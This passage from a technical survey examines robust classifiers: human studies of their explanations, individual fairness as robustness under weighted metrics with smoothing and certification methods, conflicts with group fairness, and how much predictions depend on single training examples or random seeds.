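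The example images were either photographs or synthetic pictures, which a program makes by changing an image until it activates the unit as strongly or as weakly as possible. With photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and few of the differences between networks were significant. If people without examples can only guess, 80% accuracy corresponds to an explanation utility of about 0.3. With synthetic pictures, people did significantly better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the standard one, and better than on any other network except GoogLeNet. But photographs were still far more helpful, even for the robust network.

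This supports part of what Engstrom and colleagues concluded by eye. Synthetic pictures made from robust networks are more informative as well as more attractive. However, the results with photographs provide no evidence that the robust units are much easier to understand.

The task was also as easy as the researchers could make it, because the two new photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. They repeated it with slightly less extreme photographs for the standard ResNet-50 and one other network. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and nearly to chance when they were synthetic pictures. The researchers didn't run this version on the robust network, so that network's advantage may not extend beyond the most extreme images.

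Bhusal and colleagues instead asked for the opinions of 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. They showed each student gradient maps for ten pictures of clothing and ten from CIFAR-10. Each picture came with a map from each of the three networks, in random order and without the network's name. The students rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and on whether it made them trust the classification.

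| Network | Enough information | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| Adversarially trained | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| Adversarially trained, smoothed | 3.33 | 3.14 |

The differences were statistically significant. When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map the most comprehensible, 27% chose the adversarially trained network's and 15% the standard network's. Many described the standard network's maps as too noisy, and the adversarially trained network's as sharper but incomplete.

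These ratings are good evidence that the maps look clearer, but they don't show that the students understood the networks better. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed network classified 80.8% of clean images correctly, compared with 90.9% for the standard one, yet the students trusted the smoothed network more. A clear map could do harm if it makes people trust a less accurate classifier. A better test would include wrong classifications and measure whether the maps help people spot them.

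There is very little evidence that explanations from robust models help people. Zimmermann and colleagues set a task with right and wrong answers, but it concerned single units, and only one of the nine networks was robust. Neither they nor Bhusal and colleagues asked people to use a map to predict or correct a classification. Nourelahi and colleagues regard human performance on a task as one of the most objective measures of a map, but found it too expensive to test for all their combinations of network and method. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units by their method would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They have published their data so that others can develop automatic measures that match human judgements.

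## Individual fairness as robustness under a weighted norm

Unlike a person's understanding of a saliency map, individual fairness has an exact definition, which closely resembles the definition of robustness. The two definitions differ mainly in what counts as similar. For fairness, someone has to decide which differences between people should matter for a loan or a job.

### Treating similar people similarly

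Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed the definition. Their model $M$ gives each person $x$ a probability for every possible outcome, such as a 70% chance of a loan. It is individually fair if, for every pair of people $x$ and $y$,

$$D(M(x),M(y))\le d(x,y).$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two people for the task. $D$ is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their outcome probabilities. With only two outcomes, it is the absolute difference in the probability of either outcome. If two applicants are 0.05 apart and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 65% and 75%.

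The individual fairness condition becomes a robustness condition when images replace people and a multiple of the pixel norm replaces $d$, because it then limits how far a small change to an image can move the output. *fAux* (2022) notes that the two criteria are nearly identical in form but serve different purposes. Researchers test robustness to find weaknesses to abnormal inputs, and fairness to find out whether a model is sensitive to protected attributes such as race.

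The fairness condition is also more uniform, because it applies equally to every pair of people, however close they are to the decision boundary. The radius that randomized smoothing certifies varies from image to image.

Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose the distance, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. Very different models can satisfy the condition under the same distance. A bank could satisfy it by giving everyone the same chance of a loan. Two advertisers using the same measure of creditworthiness could both satisfy it even if one targets people with good credit and the other targets people with poor credit. The researchers showed that a company can find the fair model that minimises its loss by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Differential privacy, which limits how much one record can affect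 the answer to a database query, is a special case of the fairness condition, with databases in place of people.

### Finding the metric that a model already satisfies

Choosing $d$ is the hard part. In *Individual Fairness Revisited*, Yeom and Fredrikson (2020) instead start with a model and look for its minimal metric, the smallest distance function in some family under which the model is individually fair. People can then judge whether that distance is reasonable, which may be easier than inventing one.

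If the family includes every possible distance, the minimal metric is the difference between the model's outputs. Two people are then "similar" whenever the model treats them alike. So every model, including one that openly discriminates by race, is individually fair under some metric. A claim of individual fairness therefore means little until someone has examined the metric.

Yeom and Fredrikson therefore consider only weighted $L^p$ metrics, in which each feature $i$ has its own weight $w_i\ge0$:

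$$d(x,y)=\Big(\sum_i w_i\,|x_i-y_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

For a linear regression with coefficients $\beta_i$, they proved that the unique minimal metric in this family has $p=1$ and $w_i=|\beta_i|$. Suppose a credit score is 0.5 times income minus 0.2 times debt plus 0.4 times a rating of the applicant's postcode. Two people who differ only by 1 in income and 1 in debt are then $0.5+0.2=0.7$ apart.

- If one of them has the higher income and the lower debt, the effects add up and the scores differ by exactly 0.7.
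- If the same person has both the higher income and the higher debt, the effects partly cancel and the scores differ by only 0.3.

Smaller weights would not cover the first case. A reviewer can also see from the metric that the postcode rating counts for nearly as much as income, which the lender would have to justify.

### Smoothing a model to fit a metric

A neural network has no such coefficients to read off. For these models, Yeom and Fredrikson choose the metric first and then use randomized smoothing to make the network satisfy it. The smoothed model $h$ keeps the probability of every answer that the original network $f$ gives under noise $t$, not just the most common answer:

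$$h(x)[y]=\Pr\big[f(x+t)=y\big].$$

The guarantee depends only on the noise, so it holds for any $f$, however fragile.

The first method, Laplace smoothing, works for every weighted $L^p$ metric. It draws noise $t$ with density proportional to $e^{-2d(0,t)}$. If two people are a distance $d$ apart, the noise densities around them differ by at most a factor of $c=e^{2d}$, so their probabilities of receiving any given answer differ by at most the same factor. The total variation distance between their answer distributions is therefore at most $(c-1)/(c+1)$, which never exceeds $\tfrac12\ln c=d$.

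The second method uses Gaussian noise and applies to weighted $L^2$ metrics and models with two possible answers. Each feature gets independent noise with variance

$$\sigma_i^2=\frac{1}{2\pi w_i}.$$

The proof looks for the network that would treat two given people most differently.

1. The noisy copies of each person form a Gaussian cloud. The two clouds have the same shape but different centres.
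2. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about telling two distributions apart, the most discriminating network says "yes" wherever the second cloud is denser than the first by some fixed factor. For two Gaussian clouds of the same shape, that region has a flat boundary, so only the direction perpendicular to it matters.
3. Measured in standard deviations, the two centres are $\sqrt{\sum_i(x_i-y_i)^2/\sigma_i^2}=\sqrt{2\pi}\,d(x,y)$ apart along that direction.
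4. The difference between the two people's probabilities is the area under a standard normal curve over an interval of this length. The curve is never higher than $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the area is at most $d(x,y)$.

Suppose there are two features, with weights 1 and 0.01, and two people who differ by 0.1 in the first and by 1 in the second. Their distance is

$$\sqrt{1\times0.1^2+0.01\times1^2}=\sqrt{0.02}\approx0.141,$$

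so their predicted probabilities differ by at most 14.1 percentage points. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.4 on the first feature and 4 on the second. The bound is nearly exact at this distance, since the most discriminating network would produce a difference of just under 14.1 points.

A weight near zero means that the model can hardly use a feature. The probabilities for two people who differ by 1 in the second feature alone can differ by at most 10 points, and with a weight of 0.0001 this falls to 1 point, because the noise hides most of the feature's effect. A weight of exactly zero would require infinite noise, which amounts to deleting the feature. A large weight lets the model use a feature freely. With a weight of 1, a difference of 1 in the feature allows the probabilities to differ by 100 points, which is no limit.

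The uniform limit on probabilities still gives people different margins of safety. With all weights equal to 1, someone with a 70% probability of "yes" is at least 0.2 away from anyone whose most likely answer is "no", while someone at 55% may be only 0.05 away. With the same noise, Cohen and colleagues' formula gives radii of 0.21 and 0.05.

Yeom and Fredrikson also use Gaussian smoothing for weighted $L^1$ metrics, arguing that an $L^2$ distance is never larger than the $L^1$ distance with the same weights. Under their definition, this inequality can fail when a weight is below 1. For example, a difference of 1 in a feature with weight 0.01 is a distance of 0.01 in the $L^1$ metric but 0.1 in the $L^2$ metric. Squaring the weights before computing the noise fixes the argument but requires ten times as much noise on this feature.

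### The cost in accuracy

In their experiments, Yeom and Fredrikson trained a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, and a neural network with two hidden layers on each of four datasets. They set the metric's weights proportional to those of the logistic regression and scaled them to average 1.

| Dataset | Inputs | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5 numerical features of a person | Income above $50,000 a year |
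| COMPAS | 8 features of a defendant | Reoffending within two years |
| Strategic Subject List | 8 numerical features | Chicago police's score for the risk of involvement in a shooting |
| Seizure | 178 readings from one second of brain activity | Whether the person is having a seizure |

They estimated each smoothed probability from 100,000 noisy copies. For any given pair of people, the estimates have a less than 0.02% chance of exceeding the fairness limit by more than one percentage point.

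The networks with Gaussian smoothing roughly matched or exceeded the logistic regressions. Laplace smoothing did worse, even for the $L^1$ metrics that suit it best in theory, because it more often produces noisy copies that are very different from the original person. On the first three datasets, the unsmoothed network's accuracy was within 1.5 percentage points of the logistic regression's, so it had little advantage to lose from smoothing. Seizure is more informative because the network scored 96.6% there and the linear model 82.2%. Gaussian smoothing for the $L^1$ and $L^2$ metrics kept the network within 0.2 points of its original accuracy on that dataset.

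The guarantee on Seizure may be very loose, however. With 178 weights that average 1, two recordings that differ by 0.1 in every reading are $\sqrt{178\times0.01}\approx1.33$ apart in the $L^2$ metric. Probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the condition doesn't constrain this pair. On Adult, with five features, the same differences give a distance of 0.22. An average weight of 1 is thus a much weaker requirement when there are many features, which may explain part of the high accuracy on Seizure.

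### Why yes-or-no decisions lose the guarantee

The guarantee covers the smoothed model's probabilities, but it no longer holds once a lender takes the most likely class by approving everyone above 50%. Two applicants who are only 0.02 apart under the metric may have probabilities of 51% and 49%, so one gets the loan and the other doesn't. The accuracies above are for decisions of this kind, so they describe a version of the model that isn't individually fair. Yeom and Fredrikson therefore also report the average probability that the model assigns to the right answer.

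If people's features vary continuously, any yes-or-no rule that accepts some applicants and rejects others must treat some pair of nearly identical possible applicants differently. A chain of possible applicants, each almost the same as the next, connects any accepted applicant to any rejected one, and the decision has to change somewhere along it.

Dwork and colleagues proved that further processing of an outcome drawn at random from the model's probabilities does not break the condition. A lender could therefore approve the first applicant with 51% probability and the second with 49%. That satisfies the definition, but two identical applicants could get different decisions by chance. Using the probability itself is more practical where the task allows it, for example by setting an interest rate that changes gradually with the score.

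### Training against comparable people

Smoothing is only one way to get fairness from robustness methods. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, adapted adversarial training. They were inspired by correspondence studies, in which an investigator sends out the same CV under names common in different ethnic groups. Their algorithm, SenSR, changes each training example to raise the loss as much as possible, minus a penalty for distance:

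$$\max_x\;\ell(x,y_i)-\lambda\,d(x,x_i)^2.$$

It then trains the model on the changed examples, much as PGD training does. The distance ignores "sensitive directions", which an expert can supply or researchers can learn from data. If the sensitive direction is $(0.6,0.8)$, two people whose features differ by $(3,4)$ are at distance 0, because their difference lies along that direction. Two people who differ by $(4,-3)$ are at distance 5. The search can move along the sensitive direction without adding distance, so training penalises the model for using that direction at all.

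SenSR enforces a somewhat different kind of fairness from the original definition. It compares the output on a changed example with the true label rather than with the output on the unchanged example, so it also rewards accuracy. Yurochkin and colleagues' guarantee covers the average loss over a whole dataset, with one budget for all the changes. The classifier could still treat a few people very differently from others like them if this hardly affects the average.

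### Certificates for one person and for every pair

In *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020) certify decisions for one person at a time. They divide the work among a regulator, an organisation that holds the data, and a company that makes the predictions.

1. The regulator defines similarity as a logical rule. For example, two people might count as similar if all their categories except race are the same and their numerical features differ by at most a fixed amount.
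2. The data holder trains an encoder, a network that turns each person into a list of numbers, to place similar people close together. It repeatedly searches for similar people whom the encoder places far apart, and trains on them.
3. For a given person, the data holder computes a box that contains the encodings of everyone similar to that person.
4. The company proves that its classifier gives the same answer throughout the box.

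Step 4 is an ordinary $\ell_\infty$ robustness certificate, so the company doesn't need to know the regulator's rule or see the original data. The method certified up to 72.6% more people than standard representation learning. It fails to certify some people who are treated fairly, because the box also contains encodings that no similar person has. Each certificate covers one person, so the method can leave people near the decision boundary uncertified and still work with classifiers that give yes-or-no answers.

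Photographs have no race column that a rule could exclude. In *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021) used an image generator's internal representation to describe the set of people similar to a given person. They combined adversarial training with randomized smoothing to place these people provably close together, and report up to 90% more certified individual fairness with little loss of accuracy.

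A certificate for one person doesn't show how the model will treat the next. Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, therefore certify all possible pairs at once. They compute the largest difference between the model's outputs for any two inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other:

$$\delta_{\max}=\max_{d(x,y)\le\epsilon}|f(x)-f(y)|.$$

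The fairness check varies both inputs over the whole input space, whereas an ordinary robustness check fixes one of them. Benussi and colleagues enclose each curved function in the network between straight-line bounds. This makes the task a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints and some whole-number variables. The solver can stop at any time and still give a valid upper limit on $\delta_{\max}$.

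Besides weighted norms, they allow the Mahalanobis distance

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{(x-y)^\top S\,(x-y)},$$

in which the matrix $S$ can also take account of how features go together. With ones on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, two people who differ by $(1,1)$ are 1.90 apart and two who differ by $(1,-1)$ are 0.63 apart. A weighted norm would give both pairs the same distance.

They also used the solver during training to find the neighbour that the network treated most differently from each example. For networks with more than one hidden layer, the certified difference at $\epsilon=0.2$ was on average 27,739 times smaller than with SenSR, and 78,598 times smaller than with training that simply left out the sensitive features. Training took about three hours on average.

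These ratios are less impressive than they look. The outputs are probabilities, so a ratio of 78,598 means that some certified differences were around 0.00001, which was also the solver's precision. Because the limit applies to every pair of similar people, it also restricts how much the network can distinguish people who are far apart. Two people at a distance of 10 are connected by 50 steps of 0.2, so their probabilities can differ by at most about 0.0005, as long as everyone along the way is a permitted input. A network with such a limit gives everyone nearly the same score. It can still classify accurately if a threshold separates these close scores, but then two very similar people can again get opposite decisions.

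### Changing only the protected attribute

Some researchers use a much narrower definition, in which two people are similar only if they are identical except for a sensitive attribute. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, start with a network that provably ignores the attribute, then randomly replace the attribute's value during training so that the network doesn't learn to use it.

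They tested the method on six datasets by changing the attribute of each person in the test set and counting how often the answer stayed the same. The results for three of the tests follow.

| Dataset and attribute | Unchanged, standard | Unchanged, fair training | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, fair training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Census), gender | 96.4% | 100% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), race | 90.1% | 100% | 72.5% | 67.8% |
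| Passing the bar exam (Law), gender | 25.6% | 100% | 84.4% | 84.4% |

On the Census data, training took only about 2% longer than standard training. The theory is weaker than "certified" suggests, because the main theorem shows only that each training step preserves fairness in expectation. An actual step, based on a limited sample, could still introduce some dependence on the attribute.

A simpler way to meet this definition is to leave out the gender column. A network that never receives a person's gender can't change its answer when the gender changes, so it is guaranteed to score 100% on this test. Zhang and Sun did not include that baseline. The more difficult problem is that the network may still infer gender from the remaining columns.

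### Justifying the weights

Suppose a metric gives race a weight of 0 and postcode a weight of 1, and two ethnic groups live in postcodes whose ratings differ by 1. Any two people from different groups are then at least 1 apart, so the model may accept everyone in one group and reject everyone in the other. Dwork and colleagues call information like the postcode a redundant encoding. Redlining, the refusal of financial services to certain neighbourhoods because of who lives there, works this way.

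Benussi and colleagues found this problem in practice. They removed features such as gender and race from their training data and certified the resulting networks. At $\epsilon=0.25$, the certified limit on the difference in outputs already exceeded 0.5 for every network. A difference that large would put two people on opposite sides of a 50% threshold.

One remedy is to lower the weights of features that correlate with the protected attribute, or to ignore whole directions, as SenSR does. But income may correlate with race and also help predict whether someone will repay a loan. No theorem can determine how much of income's influence to remove, and Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying the metric is one of the hardest parts of their approach.

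That judgement is still needed when the weights come from a model. A logistic regression gives large weights to features that predict the labels. If the labels reflect past discrimination, the features that drove it may get large weights too, which would allow the smoothed network to use them.

The metric can also come from human judgement. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) learn a Mahalanobis distance from answers to questions such as "is person $i$ more similar to person $j$ or $k$?" They assume that the answers are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise comparisons into scores. They prove that their algorithm quickly converges to the true metric, and their experiments suggest that a model that is fair under the estimated metric is about as fair under the true one.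 The "true" metric here is the one behind the answers, so if the people answering treat postcode as relevant, the metric will include it.

The condition compares two people under one trained model. Even with a well-justified metric, it doesn't limit how much retraining the model on slightly different data can change a person's result.

### Equal treatment of groups

Group measures of fairness compare averages, and they can conflict with individual fairness. The simplest, statistical parity, requires each outcome to be equally common in every group. Dwork and colleagues proved that individual fairness limits the gap in outcomes between two groups to their earthmover distance, the smallest average distance that members of one group must move for their distribution to match the other's. When no two people are more than 1 apart, some individually fair model reaches this limit.

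In one of their examples, a metric based on credit scores divides people into a low-scoring and a high-scoring cluster. The low-scoring cluster contains 90% of a minority group but only 10% of the majority. If people within a cluster are at distance 0 and the clusters are 1 apart, matching the two groups means moving 80% of the minority by a distance of 1, so the earthmover distance between the groups is 0.8. A lender can thus offer good terms to 90% of the majority and 10% of the minority while treating similar people identically.

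Statistical parity allows clear unfairness to individuals. A company could interview equal shares of both groups but deliberately choose unqualified candidates from one, then cite their poor results as a reason not to hire from that group.

Another group measure, accuracy parity, requires similar error rates in every group. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that enforcing it can make a model easier to attack. They analysed a task with a single input and two classes that double as the protected groups. The first class is normally distributed around −1 with standard deviation 1, and the second around +1 with a larger standard deviation $K$. The classifier answers "second class" above a threshold. For $K=2$ and an attacker who can move each input by 0.2, their formulas give three different best thresholds, with these error rates:

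| Threshold chosen for | Clean, first class | Clean, second class | Attacked, first class | Attacked, second class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal clean errors (−0.33) | 25.2% | 25.2% | 32.0% | 28.5% |
| Fewest clean errors (0.24) | 10.8% | 35.2% | 15.0% | 38.9% |
| Fewest errors under attack (0.39) | 8.2% | 38.1% | 11.6% | 42.0% |

The second class is more spread out, so more of its members fall on the wrong side of the most accurate threshold. Equalising the two classes' errors moves the threshold towards the first class, where the inputs are densely packed. More inputs then lie close enough to the threshold for an attacker to push them across it, and the average error under attack rises from 27.0% to 30.3%. The attack also makes the errors unequal, because it raises the first class's error more.

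Robustness moves the threshold the other way, out of the dense region, and the gap in clean error between the classes grows from 24 to 30 percentage points. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding, which Tran and colleagues cite, that accuracy varies much more between classes in adversarially robust models than in standard ones, both on clean inputs and under attack.

The theory relies on strong simplifications. It proves the conflict for linear classifiers, two Gaussian classes and a limited range of $K$, and it assumes the groups are the same as the classes. In a loan dataset, however, each ethnic group would include both people who repay and people who don't. Tran and colleagues report that the conflict also appears in deep image classifiers, including ones that estimate age from a photograph, and they propose a training method that gives a better balance.

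Smoothing for individual fairness doesn't resolve the conflict, because it limits how steeply the probability changes but not where the threshold lies. When any of the three classifiers in the table is smoothed with Gaussian noise, the probability of "second class" rises gradually around the threshold, at a rate that depends only on the noise. All three are then individually fair under the same metric, whether or not their errors fall equally on the two groups.

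## How much predictions depend on one training example

An individually fair model's decisions can still depend on chance. For example, a bank might approve a loan only because a stranger's past application happened to be in the training set. In *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, Black and Fredrikson (2021) argue that such a decision is unfair because it is arbitrary, even if the model treats similar applicants alike. They measured how often a prediction depends on a single training example, and whether this happens less often in robust models.

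### Defining leave-one-out unfairness

Let $h$ be a learning rule, the whole procedure that turns a training set into a model. Write $h_S$ for the model it produces from the training set $S$, and $h_{S^{\setminus i}}$ for the model it produces when example $i$ is missing. The leave-one-out unfairness (LUF) that a person $x$ experiences is

$$\mathrm{LUF}(h,S,x)=\max_{i,k}\Big|\Pr[h_S(x)=k]-\Pr[h_{S^{\setminus i}}(x)=k]\Big|.$$

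The maximum covers every training example $i$ and every label $k$. The probabilities are over random choices during training, such as the initial weights. Suppose 90% of training runs on the full data produce a model that approves an applicant. If removing one example lowers that share to 60%, and no other removal changes it more, the applicant's LUF is 0.3.

Expected LUF is the average over the population, $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\mathrm{LUF}(h,S,x)]$. If training involves no randomness, every probability is 0 or 1, and expected LUF is the share of people whose prediction would change if some single example were removed. LUF does not depend on whether predictions are correct, so a person whom the model wrongly rejects whichever example is missing has an LUF of zero.

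### Stability and privacy

An older concept, leave-one-out stability, requires that removing an example hardly changes the model's error on that same example, on average:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\big|\ell(h_S,z_i)-\ell(h_{S^{\setminus i}},z_i)\big|\Big]\le\epsilon_{\text{stable}}(m).$$

Here $z_i$ is a training example with its label, $\ell$ is the loss, $m$ is the number of examples, and the limit on the right shrinks as $m$ grows. Black and Fredrikson used three people to show that a rule can meet this condition perfectly and still be arbitrary. The right label is 0 for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and 1 for $x_3$. A rule of the kind they describe could make these predictions:

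| Training set | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three people | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Without $x_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Without $x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Without $x_3$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Removing a person's own example never changes their prediction, so the average change in error is zero. All three people still have an LUF of 1, because each person's prediction changes when a certain other person is removed. Low LUF for everyone does imply that the rule is leave-one-out stable, because removing a person's own example can't change their chance of an error by more than their LUF.

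Differential privacy is stronger than either condition. For any two training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example, and any collection $Y$ of possible models, it requires

$$\Pr[h_S\in Y]\le e^{\epsilon}\Pr[h_{S'}\in Y]+\delta.$$

The $\epsilon$ in this formula is a privacy parameter and has nothing to do with the perturbation budget. Let $Y$ be all the models that give $x$ the label $k$, and let $p$ and $q$ be the two probabilities. Then $p-q\le(e^\epsilon-1)q+\delta$, and since $q$ is at most 1,

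$$\mathrm{LUF}(h,S,x)\le e^\epsilon-1+\delta.$$

With $\delta=0$, the bound is 0.105 at $\epsilon=0.1$, but it exceeds 1 and becomes useless once $\epsilon$ passes 0.69. Applying the condition in both directions, and also to the models that don't give the label $k$, yields a tighter bound of $(e^\epsilon-1)/(e^\epsilon+1)$, the same expression as in Laplace smoothing. This bound is 0.24 at $\epsilon=0.5$ and 0.46 at $\epsilon=1$.

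A learning rule can have zero LUF without being private. Suppose each of two classes fills a circle of diameter $d$, with the centres $3d$ apart, and a classifier copies the label of the nearest training example. Points in the same circle are at most $d$ apart, and points in different circles are at least $2d$ apart. So if each class has at least two training examples, removing one doesn't change the predicted label of any point in either circle. But the removal can move the boundary in the empty space between the circles, so someone who probes the model there could learn who was in the training set.

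### Removing examples one at a time

Black and Fredrikson used the Adult, Seizure, Fashion-MNIST, German Credit and Labeled Faces in the Wild datasets. German Credit contains the financial records of 1,000 people, labelled by creditworthiness. Labeled Faces in the Wild contains 13,000 photographs, and the task is to decide whether two of them show the same person. The networks were small, with a single hidden layer of 200 units for Adult and a few convolutional layers for the images.

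For each dataset, they trained a baseline network and then 100 more (50 for faces), each without one randomly chosen training example. They kept the random seed and initial weights the same and switched off operations that can give different results on each run. A person counted as affected if at least one of the retrained networks gave them a different prediction from the baseline. They repeated the procedure with linear models to check that the instability didn't simply come from the data.

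About 7% of people in German Credit and about 10% in Adult had a prediction that changed when one training example was removed. The share was also close to 7% on Fashion-MNIST, and it was about 77% for face matching. The lowest share on any dataset was about 4%. Every removed example changed the prediction for at least one other example.

One of the Adult networks predicted with 87% confidence that a self-employed 51-year-old woman with a bachelor's degree earned more than $50,000. Removing a 39-year-old man who had left school after 11th grade and worked in the service industry from the training data reversed this prediction, along with about 2% of all predictions. In one face-matching case, the network judged with a confidence of 0.84 that two photographs showed the same person. After the researchers removed a photograph of somebody else from the training data, its confidence fell to 0.07.

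On most of the datasets, a substantial share of the predictions reversed by removing one training example had a confidence above 90%. Some borderline predictions will inevitably change when a decision boundary moves, but a confident prediction shouldn't depend on one other person's data. With linear models, removals affected fewer people except in face matching, and they reversed predictions more than ten percentage points from an even chance only on Fashion-MNIST. On German Credit and Adult, the linear models were also within half a percentage point of the networks' accuracy, so the networks' extra inconsistency came with almost no gain in accuracy.

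The shares are probably underestimates. On Adult, a hundred removals are less than 1% of those possible, and others might affect more people. *Leave-one-out Unfairness* also calculates the shares over the whole dataset, including the training examples. The German Credit network classified all of its training examples correctly, so their predictions were unlikely to change. If all of the roughly 70 affected people were among the 200 in the test set, the share among new applicants would be about 35%.

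Another caveat is that the face-matching runs were not fully deterministic, because the program drew new pairs of photographs throughout training. With a fixed set of pairs and 25 removals, about 69% of predictions were still affected. The random pairs therefore can't be the main cause, although the network trained on fixed pairs was right only 76% of the time, compared with 87% for the original.

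### Adversarial training and smoothing

Black and Fredrikson tested the conjecture that robust models depend less on single training examples, using every dataset except faces. They trained networks with PGD and with TRADES, and applied randomized smoothing to standard networks that were already trained.

PGD and TRADES roughly doubled the share of people affected in most cases. On Adult, PGD raised it from about 10% to about 25%. On German Credit, the share nearly tripled. On Seizure, TRADES raised the share but PGD didn't. Smoothing changed the share by less than one percentage point on most datasets.

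The overall shares don't support the statement in Black and Fredrikson's introduction that adversarial training affected up to five times as many people. A fivefold rise would mean about 35% on German Credit and 50% on Adult, but their graphs for both datasets go up to only about 30%. The fivefold figure may refer only to confident predictions. Their abstract also describes the effects of adversarial training and smoothing as opposite, which is too strong for a change of less than one percentage point.

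Robust training reduced clean accuracy on some datasets much more than on others:

| Dataset | Standard | PGD | TRADES | Smoothed | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 75.0% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 75.5% | 74.5% |
| Adult | 84.2% | 82.3% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Seizure | 97.4% | 97.7% | 96.7% | 97.5% | 81.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.1% | 78.8% | 90.2% | 86.8% | 83.7% |

On Fashion-MNIST, PGD reduced accuracy by 12 points, and a less accurate network may have more borderline predictions that removing one training example could change. TRADES reduced accuracy by less than a point but was still much less consistent than standard training, so lower accuracy can't explain the whole effect.

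Batch size is a more serious problem. The adversarially trained networks used smaller batches than the standard ones, 4 examples instead of 32 on German Credit and 32 instead of 128 on Adult. For the same number of passes through the data, a batch size of 4 means eight times as many updates as a batch size of 32, and each update depends more on each example in its batch. Seizure was the only dataset where every method used the same batch size, and PGD didn't increase the affected share there. The TRADES result on Seizure suggests that adversarial training has an effect of its own, but some of the increase on the other datasets may come from the smaller batches.

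The comparison with smoothing isn't at equal robustness either. On Seizure and Fashion-MNIST, the training attacks had an $\ell_2$ budget of 3.0, while the smoothing noise had standard deviations of 0.32 and 0.22, respectively. By Cohen and colleagues' formula, even an input whose noisy copies get the same label 99% of the time has a certified radius of only 0.74 on Seizure and 0.52 on Fashion-MNIST. Black and Fredrikson report no accuracy under attack, and they tried only one budget per dataset. The German Credit budget was extreme, since it let the attacker shift every feature by a full standard deviation.

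Their results are therefore good evidence that making a network robust does not make it depend less on single examples. They are weaker evidence that, at the same level of protection, smoothing is harmless and adversarial training is harmful. Testing that comparison would require several budgets and noise levels, with the same batch size throughout.

### Fair to similar people but inconsistent over time

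Smoothing guarantees individual fairness under a weighted metric, yet it left LUF almost unchanged. Both results can hold because the fairness guarantee applies to any smoothed network, including two whose predictions differ. Suppose a bank's smoothed model gives every applicant a 90% chance of a loan, and a model retrained without one example gives everyone 10%. Both models treat similar people identically, but if the bank approves everyone above 50%, every decision changes from approval to rejection.

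Conversely, a bank that ignores its training data and approves every application with an even reference number has zero LUF, but it can give two identical applicants different answers.

Smoothing can reduce instability when removing a training example changes the network's answer only in a small region near a person's data. If 5% of the noisy copies of that data fall in the region, the smoothed probability moves by at most five percentage points. Smoothing doesn't help when the boundary shifts over an area much wider than the noise, because the smoothed boundary shifts with it. Smoothing made so little difference in these experiments that wide shifts were probably common, at least relative to the small amounts of noise used.

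### A missing example or a different training run

A bank that retrains its model may also change the random seed or the architecture. Black and Fredrikson trained networks with 100 different seeds and found that changing the seed had an effect similar in size to removing examples. It was larger on German Credit and Fashion-MNIST and smaller on Adult and Seizure. Architecture also affects how much removals matter. On Adult, a deeper network raised the affected share by nearly ten points, almost as much as PGD did. Black and Fredrikson found no general pattern across architectures, since one shallow design had lower LUF than the main network on German Credit and higher LUF on Seizure.

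A larger study involving two of the same researchers suggests that the seed matters more. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) trained 500 standard networks on each tabular dataset and 200 on each image dataset, for both kinds of change. They repeatedly drew a smaller group of networks (24 for the tabular data) and counted the test examples on which at least two networks disagreed.

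| Dataset | One example removed | Different seed |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 26.2% | 57.0% |
| Adult | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| Seizure | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Taiwanese credit defaults | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| Warfarin doses | 3.3% | 9.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.4% | 6.1% |
| Colon tissue images | 4.2% | 3.7% |

The German Credit figure for removals is much higher than the earlier 7%, as expected when counting only test examples. The study confirms that standard networks are inconsistent, but it doesn't retest adversarial training. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports the same pattern in medical AI. Small variations in training changed the predictions for individual patients, even though the models' overall performance was statistically indistinguishable.

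Explanations changed along with predictions. On German Credit, two networks, each trained with a different example removed, shared on average 49% of the five features that their input gradients ranked highest for the same applicant. With different seeds the overlap was 27%, barely more than the 20% for two different applicants under one network. Black and colleagues also proved that two classifiers can give every input the same label and have completely different gradients everywhere except near the boundary. Their construction starts from an unrelated function and adds a positive or negative constant in each region, which leaves the gradient unchanged but makes the function's sign give the right label.

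The importance of the seed raises a problem for the original measurements, because LUF averages over the randomness in training and Black and Fredrikson fixed the seed. Suppose 99% of trained networks would approve an applicant whichever example is missing, and each removal disturbs training as much as a new seed would. The applicant's true LUF is zero. But in an experiment with a baseline and 100 removals, there is a 64% chance that at least one network disagrees with the baseline, and the applicant would count as affected.

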